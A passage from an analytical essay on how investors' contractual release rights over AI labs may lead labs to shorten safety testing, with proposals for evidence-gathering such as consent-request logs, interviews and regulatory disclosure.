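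Internal drafts and emails could explain a single decision much better than statistics. The most convincing evidence would be a launch plan with six weeks of testing, a comment that the partner would object under a particular clause, and a later draft that cut the testing to three weeks. The message in which Altman asked whether Microsoft's executives could live with a proposed board is almost this direct, though no clause was involved. Courts and regulators can demand such documents, as the CMA did when it looked into Microsoft's consent provisions.

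Documents from lawsuits and investigations are a poor sample of ordinary decisions, because these proceedings usually follow a dispute. Each side's lawyers choose the passages that help their case, and careful executives talk by phone instead of writing things down. If a lab's lawyers apply the contract to launch plans, a court may also let the lab withhold their advice as legally privileged. Finding no email about a clause is therefore weak evidence that nobody thought about it.

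Confidential interviews could fill some of these gaps. Before a launch, researchers could ask a lab's managers how long a delay they think the partner would accept, then ask the partner's staff the same question. If the managers say three weeks and the partner's staff say eight, the lab is giving up testing time because its managers misjudged how long the partner would wait. It would also help to ask what the managers based their answer on, since it could be the contract itself or the memory of a tense phone call.

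People often misremember their reasons or describe them flatteringly, so interviews held before a decision are more useful than those held a year later. Former employees may speak more freely, but those who agree to talk may be unusually critical. A manager can also sincerely deny any pressure if the partner's limit has become part of the normal schedule.

A log of consent requests would provide evidence on many decisions at once. It should include formal requests, informal questions, and plans that staff withdrew or changed before anyone asked the partner. Otherwise, the log would leave out delays like those OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee caused just by asking questions. Each entry should give the original plan, the final plan, the date of each change, who brought up how the partner would probably react, and whether anyone at the partner had already commented.

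That last detail matters because a hint from a partner is different from a lab's own guess. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam criticised the idea of a "nondecision" partly because it mixes covert control with a general bias in how an organisation works. A log can separate the two only if staff record who spoke to whom. It can't capture plans that nobody thought of proposing, and staff may stop writing things down once they know outsiders will read it.

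### What disclosure would help

The companies don't have to publish most of this information. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed".

The most useful disclosure would be the wording of any clause that covers when, where or to whom a lab may release a model, and the date of every change to it. Labs could leave out the prices. The wording would have settled whether Anthropic has a parity term and whether a small trial counts as shipping under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Labs could also publish yearly counts of formal requests, informal consultations and withdrawn plans that concerned safety. Planned launch dates and testers' requests are more sensitive, so a regulator could keep them confidential and let approved researchers analyse them.

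US regulators already have some of the powers they would need. FTC staff note that Section 6(b) lets the agency demand "annual or special" reports, so it could repeat its study every year and add questions about safety decisions. Securities rules are less suitable because they exist to inform investors.

The companies have reasonable objections to publication. Rivals would learn from a lab's contract terms what it had to give up, and its next supplier could demand the same. Planned launch dates would help competitors time their own releases. Details of why a model was late could point attackers to a weakness that the lab hasn't fixed. Most of these objections apply to prices, dates and test results, and are much weaker for a sentence defining what counts as a release. Publishing the sensitive parts a year or two later would reduce the harm further, but the information would then be less useful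 to anyone trying to influence the next launch.

The time needed to keep the log is a smaller problem, at least if it covers only major models. If a lab released 30 a year, with 40 entries for each and ten minutes per entry, the log would take 200 hours a year. The log could do more harm by discouraging candour. A partner's engineer who has found a fault may hesitate to mention it if the comment will appear in a log of outside interference. Lawyers might route every conversation through themselves to keep it privileged. A regulator could reduce this risk by treating safety warnings separately from requests to launch sooner, but people would still disagree over which was which.

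Published counts could also mislead the public. A lab that reported no refused requests would be tempted to present this as proof of its independence. Publishing counts of withdrawn plans would make that harder, but a lab could keep those counts low more easily than any other figure. Confidential access for independent researchers therefore seems more valuable than a short public table. The researchers should be allowed to name the partnership each finding concerns.

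### What would count against each view

If a partner gave up a right over releases but the lab still depended on the partner just as much, unchanged testing would count against the anticipation view, and longer testing would count against the dependence view. One launch with unchanged testing wouldn't be enough to reject the anticipation view, because habits last and dependence alone might have kept testing the same. But if testing stayed the same over several launches, and interviews showed that the people setting the dates had never known about the clause and that no lawyer or checklist had applied it for them, the clause is very unlikely to have influenced them. The anticipation view would also be weaker if managers expected the same reaction from partners with strong and weak rights.

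The view that these rights protect the investment without affecting safety combines two claims, that the rights cover only financial matters and that financial vetoes don't affect safety. An unredacted contract that let an investor approve releases or safety budgets would disprove the first, though it wouldn't show that the investor had influenced anything. The second would be false if, for example, a partner had approved a share sale only after the lab promised an earlier launch. A lab cutting its testing to keep that partner friendly before the sale would be equally strong evidence, even if the partner had asked for nothing. The CMA's redacted footnote about OpenAI's restructuring leaves open whether safety was involved.

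A comparison between labs could also count against the dependence view. Suppose a lab with plenty of cash and several suppliers kept shortening its tests for a partner with a veto, while a lab with a single supplier and no veto over its releases regularly refused to shorten its own. Dependence would then be a poor predictor of which labs give way. If testing became longer only when the veto right and the dependence had both ended, neither the anticipation view nor the dependence view would be right in its simple form, because either the veto or the dependence could have been enough to keep tests short.
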